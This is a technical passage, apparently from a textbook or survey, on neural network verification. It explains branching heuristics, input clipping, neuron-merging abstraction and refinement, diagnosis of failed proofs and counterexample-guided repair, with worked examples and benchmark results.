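An early split affects every case below it, so a poor one can multiply the work. In the small network, splitting x2 at 0 gives a bound of 2.67 for each half. The verifier must then split x1 at 0 and at 0.5 in both halves, so the proof takes eleven bound computations instead of five.

A simple rule is to halve the widest input range. Bunel and colleagues improved on it by trying a split on each input, computing a fast bound for both halves, and choosing the input whose looser half has the tightest bound. Because this tests every input, the time for each decision grows with the number of inputs. For ReLU splits, their rule BaBSR instead estimates how much fixing each neuron would improve the bound, using the weights and ranges the verifier already has. It needs no trial splits, so it can score every unstable neuron.

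Filtered smart branching, which Wang and colleagues also tested, uses BaBSR's estimated scores to shortlist neurons. It then computes bounds for both cases of each shortlisted neuron and picks the one that improves the bounds most.

Even accurate trial bounds can mislead a verifier that looks only one split ahead. These are the possible first splits of the small network:

| First split | Bounds of the two cases |
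|---|---|
| x1 at 0 | 1.33 and 2.67 |
| x2 at 0 | 2.67 and 2.67 |
| Either neuron | 2 and 3 |

Fixing a neuron is the worst choice when judged by the looser case. But fixing the second neuron lowers every bound to 2, which is much better than halving if the threshold is 2.1.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, therefore try splits two levels deep. Their method shortlists 10 or 15 neurons. For each, it tries splitting that neuron and then a second one in both resulting cases, computes bounds and scores the outcome. The verifier then restores its previous state and makes the split that scored best. Because these trials take time, the method uses them only near the start of the search and then returns to a faster rule.

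The version for Marabou counts how many other neurons each trial makes stable. If a split stabilises a neurons in one case and b in the other, its score is

a·b/(a + b + 1).

A split that stabilises nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores 2.3. The rule favours balanced splits because the verifier has to prove both cases.

The effect of lookahead on Marabou's results varied greatly between benchmarks. On 235 properties whose regions are defined by patterns of active neurons, lookahead raised the number solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. Other lookahead settings solved between 36 and 47, so part of that gain may depend on the settings. On networks used in computer systems, lookahead raised the number solved with Marabou's own splitting rule from 82 to 94 out of 120. On four networks that classify digits, with 500 properties each,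 the change ranged from three fewer properties solved to eleven more.

The trials also slowed easy problems. One property took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, most of it spent on lookahead. But on a hard property, the total time fell from 538 seconds to 66, including 7 seconds of lookahead.

The gains were smaller in alpha-beta-CROWN, which already used filtered smart branching. Davis and colleagues found average speedups of 15% to 24% on properties that required branch-and-bound, and the verifier solved two more properties across six benchmarks. Filtered smart branching looks one level ahead, which apparently already provided much of the benefit.

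### Splitting where the approximation failed

Another way to choose a neuron is to look at the corner of the input box where the linear bound reaches its extreme value. If that corner is a spurious counterexample, the error comes from the neurons' relaxations at that point.

The counterexample-guided rule by Li and colleagues scores each neuron by multiplying its effect on the bound by the gap between its upper line and the true ReLU at the spurious counterexample. Their two neurons have input ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. If both have the same effect on the output, and the first receives 8 at the counterexample while the second receives 0, the gaps are 1 and 2. The rule therefore splits the second neuron, although its range is less than half as wide.

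It does not count gaps below the ReLU, because tuning α can already reduce them. Counting them raised the average number of splits on one CIFAR-10 network from 578 to 43,855, among properties that both versions solved.

The next table compares the rule with BaBSR and filtered smart branching, giving the average number of splits and the average time per property.

| CIFAR-10 network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | Filtered smart branching |
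|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |

On the wide network, the counterexample-guided rule had a slightly lower median number of splits than BaBSR, so a few difficult properties caused its higher average. Trial bounding needed the fewest splits on all three networks, but each decision took longer, and it was the slowest overall on the deep network. The counterexample-guided rule is most useful when each problem needs few splits and trial bounding would take more time than it saves.

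Verifiers can also learn the choice from experience. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide it.

### Skipping intermediate cases

Branch-and-bound normally computes a bound after every split, even when several more splits will clearly be necessary. The method in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes several neurons at once before computing the next bound. If the bound is still too loose, it fixes more. If the bound proves the property, the method searches back along the same path for the earliest point at which it could have stopped, so that one larger case replaces many smaller ones.

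This search works best if bounds never get looser after a split, but alpha-beta-CROWN does not guarantee this because it tunes its slopes separately for each case. On five networks, Ren and colleagues found that the bound got looser from one case to the next in 0.1% to 3.4% of steps. Their method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

### Discarding parts that the bound already proves

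A linear bound can fail on a whole region and still prove the property on part of it. On the small network, the first bound is y ≤ x1 + 2. This is below 2.5 when x1 < 0.5, so only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5 remain to be checked. Recomputing the linear bound on that smaller region gives 2.4, which completes the proof with two bound computations and no split. For the threshold of 2.1, repeating this step takes five bound computations, compared with eleven for halving.

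*Clip-and-Verify* builds this idea into branch-and-bound. The remaining inputs satisfy a linear inequality, but they usually do not form a box. The method has two ways of using the inequality:

- Relaxed clipping replaces the remaining region with the smallest box around it. For one inequality, a short formula gives the new limit for each input.
- Complete clipping keeps the inequality itself and uses it to tighten the ranges of individual neurons, through multipliers like those in beta-CROWN.

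Complete clipping can help even when the box does not shrink. Suppose the remaining inputs satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The smallest box around them is still the whole square, so relaxed clipping gains nothing. But if a neuron's input is 2·x1 + x2, which equals x1 + (x1 + x2), the constraint means that this input is at most x1. Complete clipping therefore lowers its upper bound from 3 to 1.

The same methods work after ReLU splits, because bound propagation can turn a condition on a hidden neuron into a linear inequality on the inputs. This helps in large networks, where verifiers often compute the hidden neurons' ranges only once because repeating the full propagation after every split takes too long. In one example with three hidden layers, full propagation takes 10 seconds per case, while evaluating the stored linear bounds on the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

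The table gives the number of cases and the total time on three benchmarks that use input splits. Relaxed clipping here means the version that first splits a box and then clips each half.

| Benchmark | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142.3 million (115 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| Aircraft networks | 7.2 million (281 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
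| Computer systems | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, 79% and 52%, but verification time did not fall in proportion. On the computer-systems networks, verification took almost twice as long as without clipping, because the extra work on each case outweighed the small further reduction in cases. Clipping let the verifier prove one more property on the aircraft networks and no more on the other benchmarks.

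Clipping made more difference on harder problems. For a stability proof of a drone controller, the verifier without clipping ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. Only complete clipping finished a version with a larger region, which took 29 hours.

### Cutting the input region at an angle

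Halving an input always cuts parallel to the sides of the box, while the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive inputs is usually tilted. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show how badly these can match. Their example is again the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, computed as

x + ReLU(y − x),

and the property is that the output is at most 1. The margin is zero. However often the verifier halves the inputs, some box still contains points on both sides of the line y = x near the corner (1, 1), and its bound stays above 1. A single cut along y = x makes the neuron stable on each side and completes the proof.

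For a neuron in the first layer, such a cut is the same as fixing the neuron. A deeper neuron's input is not a linear function of the network's inputs, so the method cuts using the neuron's linear bounds instead. This creates up to three pieces: one where the lower bound shows the neuron is active, one where the upper bound shows it is inactive, and one where its state is uncertain. The method then rotates the coordinates so that a side of the new box lines up with the cut, and runs ordinary bound propagation again.

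Hjort and Rezine compared their tool, DCut, with ReluVal, an older verifier that halves input ranges, on the aircraft networks. DCut needed fewer cases on 93.5% of the problems. On one problem, DCut needed 64 final cases and ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the problems, because it solves linear programs to find the limits of each new piece.

### Splitting by which pixels change

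Some input regions can be split in a different way. Suppose an attacker may change any five pixels of a handwritten digit by any amount. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose the five pixels, and the smallest box around all the resulting images contains every possible image.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits this problem by which pixels change. A case might require that at least two of the changed pixels lie in a given set. If the bound is too loose, the verifier either divides the set into smaller, overlapping sets that still cover every pair of pixels, or specifies one more pixel that may change. Once it has specified all five pixels, it can pass the case to a mixed-integer solver.

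The verifier can bound a case without listing the possible combinations of pixels, because a linear function reaches its extreme value when the attacker changes the pixels that affect it most. The verifier therefore ranks the pixels by their effect and picks the highest-ranked ones that the case allows. With five changed pixels, Deng and colleagues' method verified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks, in an average of 75 seconds, while the best earlier method verified 42.5%. On convolutional networks, their method verified 85.9% and the best earlier method 61.4%.

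## Verifying a smaller network in place of the original

The methods so far approximate what a network computes but keep all its neurons. A verifier can also approximate the network itself by merging neurons until few enough remain for an exact search. If the smaller network's output is never below the original's, proving that the smaller network's output stays below the threshold proves the same for the original.

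### Merge, verify, restore

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build this idea into a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which other branches of formal verification already used. Pulina and Tacchella had earlier applied a similar loop to neural networks, but they approximated the activation function and kept all the neurons. The loop has four steps:

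1. Merge neurons to get a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's on every input in the region.
2. Run a sound and complete verifier on the smaller network. If it proves the property, stop, because the property holds for the original as well.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If the original also violates the property, report the counterexample and stop.
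4. If the counterexample is spurious, separate some of the merged neurons and return to step 2.

The loop always ends because there are finitely many merges to undo. In the worst case, the verifier has to solve the full network.

### The merging rule

The rule depends on how each hidden neuron affects the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value can only raise the output, and decreasing if lowering its value can only raise the output. Many neurons are neither, because they raise the output along one path and lower it along another. The method first replaces each of these with copies that keep its incoming weights and divide its outgoing connections among them, so that each copy is either increasing or decreasing and the network still computes the same function.

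Elboher and colleagues also require all the outgoing weights of a copy to have the same sign, so one neuron can turn into four. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) drops this requirement and needs at most two copies of each neuron.

The method can then merge two neurons of the same kind in the same layer. For increasing neurons, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two original values for each incoming weight and for the bias. For decreasing neurons, it takes the smaller. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original ones. A merged increasing neuron has a value at least as large as that of either neuron it replaces, and its outgoing weights account for both, so merging them cannot lower the network's output.

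This argument fails if an input to the merged layer is negative, because a larger weight then gives a smaller product. In later layers the inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, but the first hidden layer takes the network's own inputs, which can be. In the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both hidden neurons are increasing, so applying the rule directly merges them into 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). At the input (1, −1), the merged network gives 0, but y is 2. If x1 were at most 1 and x2 ranged from −1 to −0.5, the merged network would never exceed 1, and a verifier would wrongly conclude that y stays below 1.5, when it can reach 2.

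Shifting the inputs solves this. With u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1, both inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the same network becomes

y = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 2) + ReLU(u1 − u2).

The larger incoming weights are 1 and 1, the larger bias is 0, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is

2·ReLU(u1 + u2).

Its maximum is 8, at u1 = u2 = 2, while the true maximum is 2. Raising the first neuron's bias from −2 to 0 contributes 2 to the error of 6, and raising the second neuron's weight on u2 from −1 to 1 contributes the other 4.

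The merged network is very easy to verify because its only neuron is always active, but the result is useless because the counterexample is spurious. It corresponds to x = (1, 1), where the original network returns 2. The only possible refinement separates the two neurons and restores the original network, which the verifier then has to solve. Plain interval propagation had already given a better bound, 4, with much less computation.

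Merging neurons loses less precision when their incoming weights are similar. If the second neuron were ReLU(x1 + 0.9·x2), the merged network's maximum would be 4.2, compared with a true maximum of 3.9.

Elboher and colleagues tried two ways to decide how far to merge. One keeps merging until each layer has at most four neurons. The other merges the most similar pairs first and stops once a sample input violates the property. They expected the second to be faster, but merging as far as possible was almost always faster, even though it can require more rounds of refinement.

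### Freezing neurons and undoing merges in order

NARv, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, can also freeze a neuron. It replaces an increasing neuron with its upper bound, or a decreasing neuron with its lower bound, and adds the resulting constant to the biases of the next layer. Freezing the second neuron of the small network gives

ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2,

whose maximum is 4 instead of 8. NARv estimates how much precision each operation would lose and picks the better one.

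Refinement also has to take the order of the merges into account. Suppose two neurons feed two others, with weights 3 and 1 from the first neuron and 1 and 2 from the second. Merging the later pair first keeps the larger weight from each earlier neuron, 3 and 2, and merging the earlier pair then adds these to give 5. In the opposite order, merging the earlier pair gives sums of 4 and 3, and merging the later pair keeps the 4. Because the two orders produce different networks, undoing merges in an arbitrary order might not leave a valid over-approximation. NARv records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

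### Experiments with Marabou and Planet

Elboher and colleagues combined their loop with Marabou and tested it on the 45 aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. On 90 queries with a 20-hour limit, the loop solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On the queries both solved, the median solving time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The networks on which the loop succeeded averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the original (including inputs and outputs), because the method copies neurons before merging them.

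They also ran 900 robustness queries, choosing input points where the best advisory was far ahead of the second best. The loop took a median of 0.026 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for Marabou. The successful networks had only 104 neurons on average. But the loop solved 805 of the queries, while Marabou solved 893.

Liu and colleagues tested NARv on larger image classifiers with a limit of ten hours per query. The digit network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has six of 100. The table gives the number of queries solved and the average time.

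| Network and perturbation | Queries | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.02 | 25 | 25 (60 s) | 25 (100 s) |
| Digits, 0.03 | 25 | 22 (7,085 s) | 25 (972 s) |
| Digits, 0.05 | 25 | 7 (28,465 s) | 20 (8,057 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 | 12 (8,824 s) | 12 (1,582 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 12 | 4 (28,516 s) | 8 (12,545 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 12 | 0 (36,000 s) | 7 (15,201 s) |

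Merging slowed down the easiest digit queries and helped on all the others. With a different exact verifier, Planet, NARv reduced the average time on the digit network by 54% to 78%, although Planet alone could already solve every query on that network.

Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with the older loop on the aircraft networks, with a one-hour limit. At a perturbation of 0.04, NARv solved 886 of 900 queries, while the older loop solved 233 or 327, depending on its merging strategy. The networks on which NARv succeeded had an average of 229 hidden neurons. Those on which the older loop succeeded averaged 684 or 884, so it was usually working on a network more than twice the size of the original.

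### Raising the threshold after merging

Merging often raises the network's output on every input. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) presents CEGARETTE, a method that uses this increase. If the merged network's output is at least d higher than the original's throughout the region, the verifier can raise the threshold for the merged network by d.

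Their example has one input x between 20 and 21 and the output

3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x),

which has to stay at or below 800. Its maximum is 714. The merged network is 7·ReLU(10x), which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470, so the ordinary loop finds a spurious counterexample and has to restore the original. CEGARETTE calculates that merging adds at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 and raises the threshold to 1,486. The merged network stays below that, which completes the proof.

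However, the calculation of d already used the fact that the original never exceeds 714, which proves the property without any merging. In general, raising the threshold in this way cannot prove anything that the bound on the original network has not already proved. Let c be the threshold, u the computed upper bound on the original network and l the computed lower bound on the merged one. If l is greater than u, the new threshold is c + l − u. The merged output is at least l everywhere, so it can stay within the new threshold only if u is at most c, which already proves the property for the original network.

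CEGARETTE still finished many more queries than the older loop, which does not compute that bound. On the aircraft networks, with a two-hour limit, it finished 851 queries and the older loop finished 397. On three digit-recognition networks, with a three-day limit, it finished 576 compared with 396 on the network with 144 hidden neurons, 718 compared with 230 on the one with 320, and 529 compared with 595 on the one with 224. The older loop did better on this last network, which has 15 hidden layers. Much of CEGARETTE's advantage may come from bounding the original network, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this. They compared CEGARETTE only with the older loop, not with bound propagation or Marabou alone.

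### Merging neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs sample inputs through the network and groups neurons that return similar values, whereas the rules above use only weights and bounds. It then keeps one representative neuron from each group, with its incoming weights unchanged and its outgoing weights replaced by the sums over the group.

The smaller network's output can now be above or below the original's, so a proof about the smaller network does not directly apply to the original. Ashok and colleagues run DeepPoly on the smaller network and then widen the bounds at each layer by the distance between each neuron and its representative. These distances serve as δ in the error recursion.

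They tested this on 200 digit images and a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons.

| Neurons removed | Images proved robust for the original | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 minutes |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 minutes |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

After 19.4% of the neurons were removed, DeepPoly could still prove 196 images robust on the smaller network, but the widened bounds were too loose to prove any of them robust on the original.

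The guarantee also has a gap, because the distances are measured only on the sample inputs. If x2 happened to be 0 in every sample, the two neurons of the small network would have equal outputs on all of them, and the measured distance would be zero. Merging them would give 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is wrong by 2 at (1, −1). The transferred result is a proof only if the distances hold over the whole input region. A verifier would have to prove that separately, for example by bounding the difference between the two neurons.

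*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) replaces a neuron with a weighted combination of others instead of a single representative. For example, if one neuron's value is always twice another's, the paper's tool, LiNNA, can remove the first neuron and add twice its outgoing weights to the second's. Grouping neurons by similar values would miss this relationship. On digit networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy.

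This is far more than the 15% or so that DeepAbstract could remove before its proofs began to fail, but accuracy on test images is a much weaker requirement than a proof. Chau and colleagues prove a limit on the output error, again assuming that each neuron's error is known, but they say the limit is not yet practical and do not present LiNNA as a verifier. Their measurements also confirm the problem with samples, because for some neurons the error on a test image was larger than on any of the images used to build the smaller network.

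LiNNA has the advantage that its smaller network is not tied to one property. Elboher and colleagues' method needs a network with a single output, so if the network has several, the method first has to build the property into it. Chau and colleagues object that the merged network is then useful only for that property.

### When merging saves time

The total time for repeated refinement depends on how fast the verifier slows down as the network grows. Suppose each round restores one neuron. If every extra neuron doubles the solving time, the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the whole loop takes less than twice as long as its final query. If the solving time hardly depends on size, fifty rounds take about fifty times as long as one. Merging therefore suits queries on which an exact search is slow, as in the NARv results.

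The final query can also be harder than the original. If the loop has to undo every merge, all the copies remain, up to 1,200 hidden neurons for an aircraft network that started with 300. Copies of the same neuron have identical inputs and are always active or inactive together, but a verifier that does not detect this may split each copy separately. Liu and colleagues think the fourfold copying is one of the main reasons the older loop did so poorly in their comparison.

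How much a network can shrink depends on the margin and on how similar its neurons are. When the best advisory was far ahead of the others, Elboher and colleagues could prove robustness on networks a third of the original size. On the robustness queries that NARv solved, its networks were only 10% to 30% smaller than the original. A large margin also makes the property easier to prove by other means, so merging neurons is often least necessary when it can shrink the network most.

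Liu and colleagues therefore suggest trying faster incomplete methods first and using merging on the queries those methods leave unresolved. They did not test this combination, and none of these experiments includes beta-CROWN or a similar verifier that runs on a graphics processor. The results show that merging can speed up Marabou and Planet on hard queries, but not that it would help a faster verifier.

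## Finding out why a proof failed

When a verifier returns "unknown", either the network violates the property or the approximation is too loose to prove it. Fixing a violation requires changing the network, while a loose approximation only needs refinement. Running the real network on a well-chosen input can sometimes show which it is.

### Testing the worst input

The corner of the input box where a linear bound is largest is a natural place to look for a violation. The test has four steps:

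1. Find the input at which the bound is largest.
2. Run the real network on that input.
3. If the output violates the condition, report a real counterexample. The property is false.
4. Otherwise, the violation at this input is spurious, but the property is still open because another input could violate it. Refine the approximation and repeat.

For the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the linear bound is x1 + 2. At (1, 0), the bound reaches 3, but the network returns 2. The violation is therefore spurious for the property that y stays below 2.5, but the same point is a real counterexample to the false property that y stays below 1.5.

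The variant with a minus sign, w = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), shows why a spurious violation does not settle whether a property holds. Suppose the property is that w stays below 1.5, which is false because w is 2 at (1, 1). With the lower slope α = 1, the upper bound is −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1. This bound reaches 3 at (−1, 1), but the network returns 0 there, so the test finds no violation. With α = 0, the upper bound is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is largest at (1, 1), where the test finds the real violation.

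An approximate star set can contain outputs that violate the property, but the extra coefficients for relaxed neurons prevent these outputs from being traced directly back to inputs. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) picks one of these outputs at random and searches for an input that produces it. The method generates random inputs, keeps the one whose output is closest to the target, and repeats the search around it. If it finds an input in the specified region whose output violates the property, the property is false. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because a random search can miss violations.

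### Which neurons cause the error

At any given input x, the gap between a linear bound and the real output divides exactly among the neurons. During back-substitution, the verifier replaces each ReLU output by a line, and only these replacements add error. If c_j is the coefficient of neuron j's output at that moment, then

bound(x) − g(x) = sum over all neurons j of |c_j| · (gap between line and ReLU at neuron j),

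where each gap is measured at the value that the neuron receives when the real network runs on x. This holds at any depth. If errors in earlier layers have widened a neuron's input range and so loosened its line, the formula counts that loss at the later neuron.

The bound on the small network is 3 at every input with x1 = 1, but the contributions differ:

| Input | Bound | Network | Error from ReLU(x1 + x2) | Error from ReLU(x1 − x2) |
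|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three inputs are equally bad for the bound, so the blame depends on which one the verifier picks. Averaging over several bad inputs would give a fairer ranking.

The formula can also help identify a remedy. In the minus-sign variant, the gap at (−1, 1) is 3. The upper line of ReLU(x1 + x2) contributes 1, and the lower line of ReLU(x1 − x2) contributes 2. Changing the slope of that lower line to 0 removes its contribution without splitting.

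Another way to find the cause is to make one neuron exact at a time and recompute the bound. On the small network, making either neuron exact on its own leaves the bound at 3, because the other neuron's line still allows an error of 1 at one of the corners. The bound falls to 2 only when both are exact, so groups of neurons or whole layers are worth testing as well.

One can also compare the computed ranges with sampled values, layer by layer. For the small network, the two agree for the sums and the ReLU outputs and differ only at y, where the computed range is [0, 3] and samples cover at most [0, 2]. But the output layer is exact, so the loss must come from the relaxed ReLUs before it. The comparison shows the layer where a loss becomes visible, which may be later than the layer where it arises. It can also overstate the loss, because samples may miss extreme values.

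These tests take extra runs. A faster estimate multiplies each neuron's largest possible error by that neuron's sensitivity, which is how strongly a small change in its value affects the output. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in training, gives the sensitivities of all neurons in one pass.

### Refining the neurons that matter most

*Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) uses this estimate to refine an approximation automatically, without splitting the problem. It represents a layer's values as a polynomial zonotope. An ordinary zonotope adds up multiples of noise symbols, while a polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of them, such as e1·e2², so it can describe curved sets.

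For each neuron, the method

1. bounds the neuron's input,
2. fits a polynomial to the activation function over that range,
3. bounds the largest difference d between the polynomial and the function, and
4. applies the polynomial to the set and adds a new noise symbol for an error of up to d.

Every neuron starts with a polynomial of order 1, a straight line. If the output set overlaps the unsafe outputs, the method raises the order in one layer and runs the network again. It repeats this until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

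Computation grows quickly with the order of the polynomial, because a polynomial of order o turns h terms into roughly h^o. A set with 100 terms would have about a million after a polynomial of order 3. The method therefore merges the smallest terms before each layer to keep their number under a cap, which adds more error.

Bounding a neuron's input also becomes harder. The expression e1 − e1·e2² always lies between −1 and 1, but bounding its two terms separately gives [−2, 2]. Ladner and Althoff avoid some of this overestimation by keeping the tightest range from any earlier round. The first round uses only straight lines, so its ranges are quick to compute and often good enough for fitting the later polynomials.

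They compared six rules for choosing what to refine: everything, a random choice, the largest error d, the largest d with a preference for early layers, the highest sensitivity, and the largest product of d and sensitivity. For each depth, they generated ten networks with random weights, two inputs, two outputs and sigmoid layers of 50 neurons, and measured the area of the final output set.

On networks with at least eight layers, counting linear and sigmoid layers separately, ranking by the product gave the smallest area in 46 of 50 cases. On networks with only four layers, it gave the smallest area in one of ten cases, and random choice did in five. Ranking by error alone mostly refined the early layers, while ranking by the product spread the refinement across the network. On deep networks, the method was up to a thousand times faster than one that raised the order everywhere in each round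 and didn't reuse old ranges.

Refining a whole layer usually worked better than refining selected neurons in it. The number of terms depends on the highest order in the layer, so raising the other neurons to the same order adds no further terms.

The sensitivity ranking may work less well for ReLUs. Ladner and Althoff compute sensitivity at one random input. If a ReLU is inactive there, its sensitivity is zero, even if its relaxation is very loose elsewhere in the region.

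They also tested the method on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoids. They chose ten images for which straight lines were enough to prove robustness to changes of 0.012 per pixel, then enlarged the perturbation until that proof failed. Refinement then succeeded on all ten, in 48 seconds on average. The six radii they list range from 0.0125 to 0.0257, so some of the gains were small. Because they chose images that were already provable at 0.012, the test does not show how often refinement would succeed in general when the first proof fails.

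Refinement helped most clearly on a control problem where a network must bring a quadrotor to a stable height within five seconds. With straight-line approximations, the reachable set grew extremely fast after a few time steps, and the verifier returned "unknown" after 15 seconds. Refining the approximation of only the first sigmoid layer was enough for a proof, which took 296 seconds. POLAR, the only other tool known to have solved this benchmark, took 1,533 seconds.

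Ladner and Althoff prove that the output set converges to the exact one if the number of rounds and the cap on terms grow without limit and the error in measuring d shrinks to zero. In practice, the cap stops the refinement.

### Searching only where a violation is still possible

A failed proof also narrows down where a violation could be. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes all the linear constraints that DeepPoly computed and adds the condition that the property fails. If no point satisfies all of them, the property holds. Otherwise, the method solves linear programs to find the smallest and largest value that each input and each unstable neuron can take in the remaining region. It then runs DeepPoly again with these narrower ranges and repeats the process.

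On the small network, this gives the same proof as clipping. Only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5 could violate the property, and the new bound on those inputs is at most 2.4.

For a digit classifier, the method treats each wrong label as a separate region. Yang and colleagues tested it on 50 images per network, with perturbations that DeepPoly found difficult:

| Hidden layers | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved after refinement | Average time with refinement |
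|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 neurons | 14 | 35 | 13 minutes |
| 6 of 100 neurons | 19 | 31 | 28 minutes |
| 6 of 200 neurons | 14 | 25 | 103 minutes |
| 9 of 200 neurons | 25 | 36 | 149 minutes |

The linear programs took most of this time, and one image on the largest network took 17 hours. Yang and colleagues also ignored rounding errors, so the results are not fully rigorous proofs.

More rounds rarely helped. On the smallest network in the table, raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 allowed two of the 15 remaining images to be proved, and raising it to 50 added no more. Repeating the process does not guarantee steady improvement, because DeepPoly chooses whichever lower line gives the smaller area. For an input range of [−2, 3] it chooses z ≥ s, which rules out an output of 0 when the input is 1. If the range shrinks to [−2, 1], it switches to z ≥ 0, which allows that output again.

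When the method cannot rule out a region, it can still measure the box that encloses that region. The measurement gives a user who gets "unknown" a guaranteed upper limit on the share of inputs that the network might misclassify. On aircraft networks, that limit was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in more than 75% of the cases tested.

### Using spurious counterexamples as training data

Spurious counterexamples can also guide changes to the network. Pulina and Tacchella did this in 2010, in one of the first attempts to verify neural networks by refinement. A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, describes their method and its limits.

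One method for proving that a network's output always stays within given limits approximates the network and passes the result to a solver. If the solver finds a spurious counterexample, the method refines the whole approximation by a fixed parameter and tries again. The counterexample triggers this refinement but does not determine where it happens.

Pulina and Tacchella also suspected that a weak spot in the approximation might point to a hidden weak spot in the network, so they added the spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained. In their experiments, the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range. They automated this correction as part of the verification loop.

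Their case study was an industrial robot arm with six joints. The network predicted the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and they proved that its predictions stayed within the safe region. It had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, so retraining it repeatedly took little time. According to the blog post, repeated retraining would probably be impractical for networks that take days to train. The post also points out that geometry gives the tip's position exactly, and that clipping an output is enough to keep it within a range.

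### The repair loop and whether it ends

If the counterexample is real, no refinement can prove the property, and the network has to change. Repair means modifying a trained network so that it meets the property while still doing its original task well. The usual method alternates between using a verifier to search for a counterexample and using an optimiser to change the weights so that the network behaves correctly on every counterexample found so far. The loop ends when the verifier proves the property.

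The property that y is at most 1.5 is false for the small network. Suppose a repair may only multiply the output by a factor v, and should keep v as close to 1 as possible. The verifier finds the worst violation, for example at (1, 0), where the output is 2v. Setting v = 0.75 lowers this output to 1.5, and the verifier proves the property in the next round.

Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which may not be the worst one. If the verifier returns (0.8, 0), the smallest correction is v = 0.9375, and the output can still reach 1.875. If the next counterexamples are (0.85, 0), (0.875, 0) and so on, approaching (0.9, 0) without reaching it, v never falls below 0.833 and the loop never ends.

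Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use a similar construction to prove that the loop may run forever with such a verifier, even for linear regression. If the verifier always returns the worst violation, their results depend on the model:

| Model and input region | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
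| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron, box | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | Not settled |
| Neural network, unbounded region | No |

The positive results hold because the worst violation is always at a corner of the region, or can be moved to one, and the region has finitely many corners. In a network with hidden layers, the worst violation can be anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. The unsettled case matters most in practice because most properties concern bounded regions.

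Boetius and colleagues did not see the loop run forever in their experiments. In a talk on the paper, they report that using the first counterexample found, rather than the worst one, made repair faster for 86% of the digit classifiers and 97% of the aircraft networks. Using the worst counterexample usually led to fewer rounds, but it took too long to find. Starting with a fast attack and calling the verifier only when the attack found no more counterexamples could also save a lot of time.

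Deciding whether a small repair exists may be harder than verification. A verifier searches for an input that violates the property, while repair requires finding a change to the weights after which no input violates it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places the repair problem, for weights on a finite grid, in a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is among the hardest problems in that class.

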